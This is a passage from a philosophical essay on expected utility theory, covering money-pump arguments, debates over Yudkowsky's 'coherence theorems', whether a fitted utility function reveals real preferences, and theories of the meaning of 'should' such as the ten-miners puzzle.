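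Perhaps making the plan changes his preferences, so that he no longer wants the assistant professorship. Then he keeps his money, but only by giving up his circular preferences, which is what he should do according to the argument. Or perhaps making the plan leaves him unable to accept later offers. That would give him an option that was not in the original story, and one could add a cost for using it.

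The remaining defence is that Mr S. cares about keeping his resolutions, or about not letting anyone exploit him. He prefers the assistant post to the full one, but he would rather be a full professor who kept to his plan than an assistant professor who didn't. Gustafsson considers this irrational because, once the reasons for a plan have lapsed, having made it is no reason to follow it, and a missed chance is a sunk cost.

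I don't think this reply is strong enough for the work it has to do.

Many people value keeping their resolutions, and Mr S. loses nothing by keeping his here. Gustafsson acknowledges that forbidding such preferences goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice, and none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms forbids them. On the other hand, if Mr S. cares about his plans, he is ranking more than just the three jobs, and his ranking of these richer options may not be circular.

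### Someone who can't compare the options

Mira has no preference between the clarinet career and law, and a raise of $10 a year doesn't change that. Suppose she has the clarinet job with the raise. Someone offers to swap it for the law job, and then to swap the law job for the clarinet job without the raise. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she accepts both, she ends up worse off, with the same job at $10 a year less.

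Nothing forces her to accept both, however. Gustafsson therefore argues for a rule of caution: don't go on to a later choice if it might leave you with something worse than you can have now and can't bring you anything you prefer. With this rule, one can build a pump that does force her. Mira has the clarinet job at full pay and hears up to four offers, which end when she accepts one:

1. the clarinet job with $10 a year less
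2. the clarinet job with $20 a year less
3. the law job at full pay
4. the law job with $10 a year less

At the fourth offer she has no preference, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her with the reduced law job, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to law at full pay, so, being cautious, she would accept it. The second offer is then a choice between the clarinet job with $20 less and law at full pay, and she might take either. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost her $20 a year, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the clarinet job with $10 less. So she accepts the $10 cut, though she could have kept her full pay by refusing every offer.

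Critics reply that she can adopt a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. By the fourth offer she would have turned down law at full pay, so she would refuse the reduced law job. For the same reason she would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, she can safely refuse the first, and she ends up with one of the two jobs at full pay.

If she can foresee the offers and her strict preferences are transitive, the policy never makes her act against a preference. To do that, it would have to rule out one option and leave her only with another that she liked less. But the policy rules out an option only if it is worse than something she turned down earlier. By transitivity, both options would then be worse than the earlier one, and she would have foreseen this and not turned the earlier one down.

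A simpler policy of swapping only for something she prefers would protect her from the two-step pump but could make her miss a gain. Suppose someone offered to let her swap the clarinet job for law, and then swap law for the clarinet job with a raise. She would refuse the first swap and miss the raise.

Gustafsson replies that when the fourth offer arrives, law at full pay is no longer available, so it wouldn't be irrational to take the reduced law job. That may be true, but it is enough for Mira that she is allowed to refuse the job and knows that she will. Gustafsson holds that the rule of caution applies even if she is certain how she will choose later. She would then have to give up $10 a year to guard against a choice she knows she won't make, which is a strange way to save her from waste.

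Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, the standard form of independence and continuity all assume completeness. If the money pump against Mira fails, only the argument against circles of strict preference and an argument for a weaker form of independence remain. This weaker form says only that mixing in a third lottery must not reverse a strict preference.

### Pumps that use gambles

Yudkowsky applies a money pump to a simplified version of Allais's problems. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first preceded by a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, you get nothing, and if it lands tails, you get the option you chose from the first pair.

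A switch is initially set to the $1 million gamble. Before the toss, a player with these preferences pays a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, she faces the first pair, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She has then spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the coin lands heads, she has spent a penny and gets nothing.

A player with foresight would not pay the first penny, because she would know she was going to move the switch back. Gustafsson's version avoids this problem by charging her at the beginning. The switch is already set to the $5 million gamble, and she can pay a penny to lock it there. If she doesn't, she will have a free chance to change it after tails, and she knows she will take it. Not paying therefore amounts to choosing the 50% chance of $1 million. She prefers the 45% chance of $5 million, even with a penny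 less, so she pays. She too could save the penny by sticking to a plan, since she would get the same gamble for free if she left the switch alone.

For continuity, Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* offers only what it describes as almost a money pump. Suppose Priya would pay £10 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. As the risk shrinks, she comes arbitrarily close to paying for nothing. But she never does, because her £10 always buys a lower risk of death, which is what she cares about most.

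### Are there "coherence theorems"?

Yudkowsky draws a more general conclusion from examples like these in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay he wrote for the explanatory website Arbital. He writes that many "coherence theorems" support the claim that people are following a *dominated strategy* unless we can view them as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy would do strictly better. Arbital's entry *Coherence theorems* describes such theorems in much the same way.

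Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people by moving the money. Leaving aside projects too large for his remaining budget, he saves as many lives as he can only if his choices fit some consistent price for a life, whether or not he has ever thought of one. But in the example, Robert already wants to maximize a single quantity, lives saved. It doesn't show that someone without such a quantity must acquire one.

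A reply published in 2023 denied that there are any theorems of the kind Yudkowsky described. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey start from axioms about preference and don't mention losses. "Dutch book" arguments show that certain people will accept bets that are bound to lose, but these arguments concern people's degrees of confidence rather than their preferences. The closest candidate is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument for expected utility. It says that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Yudkowsky concedes in footnotes that the essay's demonstrations are intuitive arguments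 that such a theorem ought to exist, not proofs of one.

In the discussion that followed, both sides accepted a more careful claim, that someone with complete and transitive preferences who avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility. Some defenders thought the correction pedantic because every theorem has assumptions. One of them noted that nobody denies there are impossibility theorems about voting just because those have assumptions too. But the assumption people had left out here is one of the disputed axioms. The defender who made the voting comparison also found completeness reasonable, and asked for an example of a capable agent without it. Others answered that comparing every pair of options takes too much time, and that filling the gaps arbitrarily could make preferences circular. By 2026 the debate had also returned to independence. One participant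 suggested treating it like Euclid's parallel postulate and asking what theory of choice results from dropping it.

These writers mainly wanted to know what to expect of advanced AI. Yudkowsky infers that a powerful AI would seem to us to have consistent preferences, because we couldn't catch it going in circles. The 2023 reply infers that such an AI could have incomplete preferences and avoid losses by following the policy described above. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the arguments apply only to something that already has preferences its choices could frustrate.

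### A loss is not a contradiction

The story of Mr S. and his $75 contains no contradiction, though it seems absurd that he pays to end up where he began. Travellers do the same whenever they buy a return ticket, but they want the trip. As AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* remarks, they don't worry that the airline has money-pumped them. Mr S.'s $75 is a loss because he would rather have the same job with the money than without it, and he didn't want to pass through the other two jobs for its own sake.

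The argument therefore assumes that he has at least one preference, for more money. It also assumes that he has the circular preferences, because he pays the department head only to get jobs he prefers. If premise 1 were true, he would not have those preferences, so the argument can support only the normative claim.

Even then, he could ask why the loss should count for more than the three improvements that led to it, since he wanted each of them. One answer is that nobody disputes his preference for more money, and he would keep it however he sorted out the others. Any of the six ways to rank three jobs without ties would save him the $75, but the pump gives him no reason to choose one over another.

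Another answer is that inconsistency in some values tends to spread to others. Suppose someone is always indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She doesn't mind swapping $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, so she could repeat these trades until she had lost all her money. In effect, she would be indifferent between being rich and being poor. Real people with a few inconsistent preferences aren't like that, because they notice what is happening and stop. Mr S. could do the same by refusing the third trade, without first ranking the three jobs.

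## Whether fitting a utility function to someone shows that they have one

The critic in the LessWrong exchange raised an objection that would apply even if nobody ever broke an axiom. When the commenter claimed that one can define the utility function of any agent, the critic replied that this is trivially possible because no two choices are exactly alike. If we describe each choice in enough detail, some function will always favour whatever the person did. The critic's example was a strong preference for putting one's left foot forward on seeing a deodorant advertisement, on Tuesday mornings that are the birthdays of prominent Dutch politicians.

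### A function for any behaviour

The simplest way to fit a utility function to an agent is to give 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Suppose Mira takes the bicycle rather than the bus on Monday, the bus rather than the car on Tuesday, and the car rather than the bicycle on Wednesday. If her options are just three means of transport, no function fits. But if "bicycle on Monday" and "bicycle on Wednesday" are different options, she has had six options, and we can give 1 to the three she took and 0 to the three she turned down. By that function, she maximized her utility every day. A falling stone also maximizes its utility if we give 1 to falling. The function doesn't help us predict what Mira will do on Thursday, because we can't fill in the numbers until she has done it.

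The commenter replied that their own definition used functions over whole universes and didn't work this way. They thought there was no trivial way to construct such a function under which the agent would count as highly intelligent.

But a complete history of the universe includes everything Mira does. We can therefore assign a utility of 1 to every history in which she moves exactly as she actually does, and 0 to all the others. This function scores very well on the commenter's test, which compares an agent with one picked at random, because Mira gets a utility of 1 and a random agent in her place would almost certainly get 0.

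The commenter also suggested giving more weight to simple functions, though for a different reason (there might otherwise be no best function among infinitely many). This does exclude the trivial function, since writing it down takes a full record of Mira's movements. It is less clear what it leaves. Suppose the commenter's chess program plays 40 moves, of which four are reflex checks that weaken its position. We could describe its goal in several ways:

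| Goal | Length of description | Moves that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | Very short | 36 |
| Winning, with a bonus for giving check | Slightly longer | 40 |
| Making exactly these 40 moves | As long as the game | 40 |

A preference for simplicity eliminates the last goal. We can't use it to choose between the other two until we settle how much extra length a better fit is worth, and the commenter admitted to having no final formula. With a chess program, we can ask the designers. But if a person eats a biscuit whenever she is worried, we may not know whether the biscuit is a lapse or something she wants, which is what we hoped to learn from her utility function.

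### Describing the options more finely

Adding detail to the options is sometimes justified. In an example of Sen's, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the fruit basket, but would have taken one if there had been two. No function over "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices, since each would need a higher number than the other. But the guest minds taking the *last* apple. If we give 2 to taking one of several apples, 1 to taking nothing and 0 to taking the last one, the function fits both choices and describes what she cares about.

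Adding times to the options can also remove a circle of preferences. Davidson and colleagues accepted in 1955 that Mr S. would not be irrational if he changed his mind between trades. We can express this by treating "assistant professor this morning" and "assistant professor this afternoon" as separate options. His preferences then don't form a circle if he prefers the assistant post only in the afternoon.

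The usual way to fit a utility function to the common answers in Allais's problems is to include regret. Someone who turns down a certain million and ends up with nothing may feel much worse than someone who was probably going to get nothing anyway. Suppose we keep the earlier utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, but give −10 to "nothing, after turning down a certain million". Gamble B then averages 0.01 × (−10) + 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.99, which is just below the 1 for the certain million. The other pair of options doesn't change, so expected utility theory now allows the common answers. But this assumes that the regret is more than nine times as bad as a first million is good. If someone would feel little regret, the explanation is false for them, even though the utilities fit their choices.

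Without some check of this kind, we could fit a utility function to anyone's preferences, including Mr S's. We could count "assistant professor when he could have been a full professor" as a different outcome from "assistant professor when he could have been an associate professor". If we divide the other two posts in the same way, there are six outcomes and no circle. The same method works for any circular preferences.

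### Where redescription has to stop

Broome proposed that we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can say that his preferences aren't circular, since staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is not the same as staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. On Broome's principle, this defence succeeds if and only if it is rational to care about that difference. The defence clearly works for Sen's guest, because it is reasonable to care about leaving something for others.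 It seems to fail for Mr S., unless he can say why being an assistant professor is better when he has turned down a full professorship.

This gives transitivity some content again, but we now have to judge which preferences are rational before we can tell whether anyone has violated it. That is awkward for the commenter, who saw no meaningful definition of instrumental rationality without a utility function and wanted judgments of rationality to follow from that function. If Broome is right, we have to make some of those judgments before we have the function.

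This creates a dilemma for premises 1 and 2. If we may redescribe options however we like, everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, but we learn nothing about anyone from that. If we may redescribe them only where it is rational to care about the difference, the axioms have content, but intuitions about the word "preference" are no longer enough to support them.

One could try to avoid this problem by distinguishing outcomes whenever the person in fact cares about the difference, whether or not it is rational to care. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) attributes proposals of this kind to Dreier and Fumagalli. They don't require us to judge what people should care about, and they rightly rule out the regret explanation for someone who feels no regret. But we then have to know a good deal about what a person prefers before we can fit the function. And if Mr S. does care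 about which post he turned down, his preferences no longer form a circle, however odd his concern.

### Choices, evaluations or interpretations

Suppose we have agreed on how to describe the options, and a utility function fits someone's preferences. What this shows about the person depends on what utilities are. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2015) contrasts a *mentalistic* reading, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, with a *behaviouristic* one, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers usually favour the mentalistic reading.

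The behaviouristic reading goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to rid economics of utility and work only with observable choices. Beck recounts that later economists ended up using this approach to construct utility functions. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker found conditions on choices that have the same consequences for consumer demand as maximizing a utility function, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build such a function from a finite record of choices. In its philosophical form, *revealed preference theory* holds that preferences in economics are just patterns of choice. On this view, fitting a utility function to Mira's choices does show that she has one, because having a utility function just means that it fits her choices.

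Beck describes two standard objections to treating preferences as nothing more than choices. The first is that choices don't reveal preferences unless we know what the person believes. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado, and we infer that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful, we will predict Sam's later choices badly. The second is that preferences could no longer explain choices, because "she chose coffee because she preferred it" would mean only that she chose coffee because she chose it.

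In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), a reply to critics of his mentalistic view, the philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they can't choose. No single voter decides who wins an election, but voters prefer one candidate to win, and this preference explains how they vote. Maurice has such a preference too. He would rather stay at home when the alternative is Rome than stay at home when the alternative is the mountains. Nobody could give him a choice between those two outcomes, because each one includes the alternative he was offered.

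For Hausman, a preference is a comparative evaluation that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. This helps the commenter less than one might expect, because Hausman holds that the axioms don't define preferences and that incomplete preferences are still preferences. Ranking whole states of the world completely and transitively would be a remarkable intellectual achievement, so he treats the axioms as idealizations that may be accurate enough when someone is choosing among a few cars. The philosopher Erik Angner rejects this account in *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of preference.

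Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that economists must describe options as the person sees them, so that Sam chose what looked like avocado, but maintains that preferences can still be patterns of choice. According to Beck, the proposal is that a description should include any perceived feature of the situation that would change the person's choice. Beck objects that these are the features the person cares about, so the rule brings preferences into the descriptions. Taken literally, the rule also removes Mr S.'s circle, because having the full professorship among his options changes what he chooses.

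Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a positive argument for the behavioural reading. Someone might drink coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. We explain her choices by two simple desires. To fit a consistent ranking, though, we need options such as "coffee on a morning without a meeting", and she may never have thought about anything so specific. Thoma concludes that the ranking summarises her choices and that the desires explain them. People also choose out of habit or on impulse, and decision theory even fits some behaviour of rats and pigeons, so it is safer not to assume that a fitted ranking exists in anyone's mind.

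Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend a mentalistic reading that doesn't require conscious rankings. On their view, called *functionalism*, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, however the brain realizes it. Beck uses this to answer Thoma. Whatever makes the woman choose coffee on quiet mornings and tea before meetings could count as her preference, even if she is aware of only part of it. Attributing the preference to her then goes beyond the choices we have seen, because it rules out mechanisms that would produce coffee every morning. The philosopher Francesco Guala suggests a broader account on which preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, so committees, animals and robots can have them too. Hausman accepts that his own account covers only human beings.

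In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma argues that we should first look for patterns in what people choose and then ask which mental states explain them. Thoma expects that the explanation will usually be a desire for some aspect of an option, not an overall evaluation of it. If so, we could explain all of Mira's choices by what she wants without attributing a utility function to her mind. If functionalists are right instead, she could have a utility function without knowing it, but whether she does would depend on what produces her choices.

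On a middle position, a person's beliefs and desires are whatever the best overall interpretation of her would attribute to her. Ramsey took a step in this direction by assuming that people do what they think most likely to get them what they want, and using this to measure beliefs and desires from choices between bets. He thought the assumption was strictly false but useful, like Newtonian mechanics. David Lewis, in a 1974 passage that Thoma quotes, described decision theory as a systematic statement of "well-chosen platitudes" about belief, desire, preference and choice.

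The commenter's definition belongs here, since it defines an agent's goal as the one that makes the best sense of the agent. But Lewis also requires a good interpretation to attribute desires that are intelligible in someone with that person's life. This requirement rules out the deodorant advertisements, and like Broome's principle, it relies on a judgment of what is reasonable to want. The best interpretation also doesn't have to be a utility function, since Mr S.'s rule about rank and salary makes good sense of him without one.

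### The cash machine

Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, deny that we can learn from the theorems what anyone believes or wants. We can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller even though it isn't one. Similarly, we may be able to represent Mira as maximizing expected utility even if that doesn't accurately describe her mind.

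Their other example is Sherlock Holmes. Suppose his preferences satisfy every axiom, and a blow to the head then gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers, and chooses, the action that keeps her safe. Since the theorem uses only his preferences, it yields the same utility function as before, which no longer matches what he wants.

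One could object that no mind could be like this, because what people want and what they prefer can't differ so completely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an assumption that isn't part of the theorem. They then ask whether it is an empirical claim or a definition.

The boldest empirical claim about utility functions is that people satisfy the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe their actual desires. Yet many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they get special pleasure from a large percentage off. If we add something like this to the utility function for every impulse and habit, however, "utility" just means whatever part of a preference beliefs don't explain, and the claim that people maximize it is no longer interesting.

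The commenter's hedge is the weaker claim that the numbers are approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg point out that this is true of anyone if "approximately" is loose enough. For the claim to be worth making, expected utility theory should describe people better than other equally abstract theories, and they cite psychological theories that do better than it does.

The most cautious version of the claim is that a fitted utility function would describe the desires of someone who satisfied all the axioms. We know of no such person, and she might satisfy the axioms in some quite different way. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to claiming that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. There is no evidence for or against either claim.

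The alternative is to *define* a person's utilities as the numbers the theorem yields. Nobody can refute a definition, but under this one, people who violate the axioms have no utilities, and those who satisfy them maximize expected utility automatically. The advice to maximize expected utility would be useless, since it would apply only to people who necessarily follow it. One could defend the definition as an improvement on a vague everyday concept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that such a replacement should be simple, precise, fruitful and similar to the original. This one is simple and precise, but it is hardly similar if it leaves most people without utilities.

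The same gap affects claims about what people ought to do. Suppose Jones's beliefs and desires all favour drinking the fine whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. His preferences may still satisfy every axiom, because they match those of some possible person who disapproves of drink. So even if we ought to obey the axioms, it follows only that we ought to be *representable* as maximizing expected utility, not that we ought to do what best serves our own desires.

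This argument leaves open whether people have utilities. Meacham and Weisberg think psychologists should investigate belief and desire as they would any other theoretical notion. But the argument does mean that the commenter needs evidence besides a good fit. We have such evidence for Deep Blue, because its engineers built in a procedure for scoring positions, and we can inspect it. No theorem about Mira's preferences has shown that she has a comparable procedure.

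### Rival numbers for the same choices

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that when a set of beliefs and utilities fits someone's preferences perfectly, other sets fit equally well if we change the rule for combining beliefs with utilities. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through Zynda's example and several others.

Suppose Mira thinks there is a 60% chance of dry weather. As before, the beach has utility 1, the museum 0.6 and home 0. Planning to go to the beach if it is dry and stay at home otherwise has an expected utility of 0.6, the same as the museum. Zynda replaces each probability with nine times itself plus one, so 0.6 becomes 6.4, 0.4 becomes 4.6 and certainty becomes 10. To evaluate an option, we multiply each outcome's utility by its new number, subtract that utility, and add up the results. The beach plan scores (6.4 × 1 − 1) + (4.6 × 0 − 0)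 = 5.4, and the museum scores 10 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 5.4. Every option scores nine times what it did before, so the ranking stays the same. But the new numbers aren't probabilities, since those for dry and wet weather add up to 11, while certainty is 10.

Zynda responded by treating as real only what all such representations have in common. On this view, Mira may think dry weather more likely than rain, but there is no fact about *how much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. People choose instantly between betting that 2 + 2 = 4 and betting that George W. Bush is an alien, but they would need a moment to choose between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The obvious explanation is that the difference in likelihood is enormous in the first case and tiny in the second.

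*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats Zynda's numbers as a change of notation. We could similarly record lengths so that joining two sticks end to end means multiplying their numbers instead of adding them, without changing the sticks. But other rival representations describe different people. For example, suppose Nadia's confidence is always the square root of Mira's, so she is 60% confident when Mira is 36% confident, and 80% confident when Mira is 64% confident. Nadia is also cautious in the way Buchak describes, and squares each number before using it, which gives Mira's numbers. If they value the outcomes alike, the two women make exactly the same choices, even though Nadia is overconfident and cautious and Mira is neither.

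The utilities can differ too. Suppose Leila thinks dry weather only 30% likely, but cares twice as much as Mira does about outcomes in dry weather. The two differences cancel out, because 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 × 1. If she also cares 4/7 as much as Mira does about outcomes in the rain, those differences cancel out too, because 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 × 1, and Leila chooses exactly as Mira does. An AI that inferred Leila's utilities from her choices alone, assuming that she values each outcome the same in any weather, would get them wrong however many choices it observed.

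### Starting from utilities

All these difficulties arise from trying to work backwards from a person's preferences to her utilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, instead starts with a person's probabilities and utilities and works out which preferences she ought to have.

The construction begins with cases where one option is plainly better, and then adds rules about when a person should be indifferent. If she ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C. Suppose a fair coin decides the outcomes, with these utilities:

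| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

A is better than B however the coin lands. If it makes no difference which of two equally likely results brings which outcome, B and C are equally good. So she ought to prefer A to C, although C is better if the coin lands tails. Easwaran adds further rules, checking at each stage that no new rule reverses an earlier verdict, and recovers all the preferences that expected utility theory requires. Easwaran derives transitivity instead of assuming it as an axiom. The ranking can have gaps, for example if someone can't compare a life in the army with a life in the priesthood.

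This account is closer to what the commenter seems to have meant by comparing people to Deep Blue, since it says that utilities give people reasons for their preferences. But Easwaran assumes that the person has utilities, so the account doesn't help show that everyone with preferences has them.

Having utilities for the parts also doesn't guarantee a utility function for the whole. In one of Easwaran's examples, you are entering heaven and can choose how good each of infinitely many days will be, on a scale of whole numbers. Plausibly, one eternity is better than another if it is better on all but finitely many days. But no assignment of real numbers to eternities matches that ranking. If one did, the set of assigned numbers would have no largest member, because there is no best eternity. Any set of real numbers with no largest member contains a list that eventually exceeds each number in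 the set, so there would be a list of eternities whose numbers eventually exceed the number of any given eternity. But for any list of eternities, we can describe one that is better than all of them, and so must have a higher number, by making its first day better than the first day of the first eternity on the list, its second day better than the second day of the first two, and so on.

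## Whether the word "should" requires a ranking or a numerical scale

Premise 4, that "should" always refers to some utility function, is a claim about meaning. Logicians and linguists have detailed theories of what "should" and "ought" mean, and they mostly treat the two words alike. Some of these theories require only a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable, others require a ranking, and a few require numbers.

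### Acceptable worlds and better worlds

*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard version divides possible worlds (complete ways things could be) into acceptable and unacceptable ones. "Mira should drive her neighbour to hospital" is true if she does so in every acceptable world. At least one world must be acceptable, so she can't have a duty both to go and to stay at home. But no acceptable world has to be better than another. A list of rules is enough to divide the worlds, since the acceptable ones can be those where nobody breaks a rule.

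We could give every acceptable world a 1 and every other world a 0, but that would be another trivial utility function, and we would need to know which worlds were acceptable before we could assign the numbers.

Dividing worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones works badly once something has gone wrong. In an example from David Lewis, which Cariani uses as a starting point in *Deontic Logic and Natural Language*, nobody should rob you, but if someone has robbed you, other people should help. Every world with the robbery is unacceptable, so the division doesn't distinguish a good response from a bad one. Lewis therefore ranked worlds. The best worlds where someone robs you are all ones where other people then help, which makes it true that they should help if you have been robbed.

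The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed the most widely used theory of such words from the same idea. In her theory, the context supplies a set of relevant worlds and a list of standards, such as laws, duties or aims. One world is at least as good as another if it meets every standard that the other meets. "Mira should go" is true if she goes in all the best relevant worlds. An "if" clause removes the worlds where its condition is false.

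Suppose the standards are that Mira keeps her promise and that she gets to work on time, and she can't do both. A world that meets only the first standard is not better than, worse than, or equally as good as a world that meets only the second. The theory implies that she should do one or the other, but it doesn't imply that she should do either one in particular. So "should" doesn't require a complete ranking.

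"Should" can even work with a ranking that no utility function fits, such as the one in Easwaran's example about choosing how good each day in heaven will be. In that ranking, one eternity is better than another if it is better on all but finitely many days. No eternity is best, but Kratzer has a longer definition for such cases. Roughly, a "should" sentence is true if, wherever you start, you can reach a world at least as good from which no further improvement makes the sentence's content false. By this definition, you should make all but finitely many days better than a 5. From any eternity you can move to a better one in which every day is at least a 6, and every eternity better than that also has only finitely many days at 5 or below. The example is exotic, but it counts against the commenter's claim, which was about when "should" makes sense at all.

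### Ten miners

The theory has more trouble with a case that Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, made famous. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, and we don't know which. Water is about to flood the mine. We have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If we block neither, half the water goes into each shaft and only the miner lowest down drowns. Each location is equally likely, so the numbers of survivors are as follows:

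| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Clearly, we should block neither shaft. But if we rank worlds by how many miners survive, the best worlds are those where all ten do, and in each of them we have blocked the shaft the miners are in. Kratzer's theory therefore implies that we should block one of the shafts, which means risking nine lives we could have saved for certain.

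Putting the worlds where we block neither shaft at the top of the ranking doesn't help, because we also want to say that if the miners are in shaft A, we should block shaft A. The "if" clause removes the worlds where they are in shaft B but doesn't reorder the rest. The worlds where we block neither are still at the top, so we get "if the miners are in shaft A, we should block neither". As Carr explains in *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory*, no fixed ranking of worlds makes all these sentences true together. Which worlds count as best has to depend on the information we have or are supposing.

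One could try to avoid this by separating a subjective "should", which depends on what the agent knows, from an objective one, which depends on all the facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply with an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are either, but knows more about the water. If we leave both shafts open, she知道s, a wall will collapse and seal off A, so all the water will go into B. If we block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will go into each shaft. "No," she says, "you should block shaft A." Her advice is based neither on what we know nor on all the facts, since the best choice given all the facts would save all ten miners. A third sense of "should" would cover her advice, but then each new adviser could require another. It would also be odd for her to begin with "No" if she were using the word in a different sense from ours.

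Another suggestion is that "if the miners are in shaft A" is short for "if we know that the miners are in shaft A". Carr gives a counterexample. If your partner is secretly organizing a surprise party for you, you should try not to find out. But it makes no sense to say that if you know about the party, you should try not to find out. Kratzer's defenders have other replies, which let the context supply different facts for different sentences. Cariani thinks the best of them fit the evidence as well as the newer theories do.

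So far, the puzzle shows at most that a ranking must be able to change with information, although people sometimes take it to show that "should" involves expected utility.

### A cautious rule and a change of one number

The rule of making the worst case as good as possible also gives the right answer, and it uses no numerical scale. The worst case is no survivors if we block A, none if we block B, and nine if we block neither, so we should block neither. If we suppose that the miners are in A, the worst cases become ten, none and nine, so we should block A. To apply the rule, we only need to know that ten survivors are better than nine and nine are better than none, not how much better.

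*Deliberative modality under epistemic uncertainty* (Cariani, Kaufmann and Kaufmann, 2013) proposes a theory that, on Carr's reading, amounts to this rule. The theory groups worlds by what the agent does in them and ranks an option higher if it guarantees that more of the standards are met. Blocking neither shaft guarantees at least nine survivors, while blocking A guarantees none.

Now suppose the shafts are narrower, so that blocking neither saves only one miner. Under the cautious rule, we should still block neither, because one survivor is better than none. But that gives up an even chance of saving all ten people to be sure of saving one. Most people would probably say we should block one of the shafts. Carr makes the same change to a choice between envelopes. Envelope A or B contains $10, but you don't know which. You should take envelope C if it contains $9, but if it contains only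 $1, you should take A or B.

No rule based only on the order of the outcomes and their probabilities can give both answers. In both versions of the miners' case, blocking a shaft gives an even chance of the best and the worst outcome, and blocking neither gives the middle one for certain. The versions differ only in how far the middle outcome is from the others. Kolodny and MacFarlane make a similar point about driving fast through a blind crossing. You shouldn't do it if the danger is another car, even if there probably isn't one, but perhaps you should if the danger is a muddy puddle, although the chances and the order of the outcomes are the same.

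### How much the stakes show

In the theories of the logician Lou Goble and the linguist Daniel Lassiter, "should" depends on expected value. As Cariani describes this approach, a person should do something if its expected value is above a threshold, which can depend on the alternatives. Blocking neither shaft has a higher expected value than blocking one if it saves nine miners (9 against 5), but a lower one if it saves only one miner (1 against 5). Such a theory needs probabilities and a scale on which the sizes of differences in value are meaningful, so it is the kind of theory that premise 4 requires.

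But Omar would give the same two answers. He values a gamble halfway between its average and its worst outcome, so blocking a shaft is worth 2.5 to him. He would block neither shaft if that saved nine miners, and would block one shaft if blocking neither saved only one miner. If blocking neither saved four, though, expected value would favour blocking a shaft (5 against 4), while Omar would block neither (4 against 2.5). Two people could disagree about that case without either misusing the word "should". So the change from nine to one is good evidence that "should" can depend on the size of the stakes, but it doesn't favour a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function over Omar's rule.

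We could also rank the options directly, without a scale for the outcomes. Someone might judge that nine people surviving for certain is better than an even chance of ten or none, and that one surviving for certain is worse. Those two judgments are enough for the two "should" sentences. They lead to an expected utility function only if the person also ranks every other gamble and the rankings satisfy all the axioms. That condition is premise 2, and nothing about the word "should" makes it more plausible.

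Other evidence for expected value comes from a story by the philosopher Frank Jackson. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate, the leading expert, to review a book. If he accepts, he will probably never write the review. It seems that he should accept and write the review, but that he shouldn't accept. Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0, and there is a 10% chance that he will write the review if he accepts. Accepting is then worth 1 on average, less than declining, so expected value explains both judgments. But the linguist Kai von Fintel has objected that "he ought to accept and write, but he ought not to accept" sounds like a contradiction. Cariani also points out that two theories without expected utilities make the same predictions.

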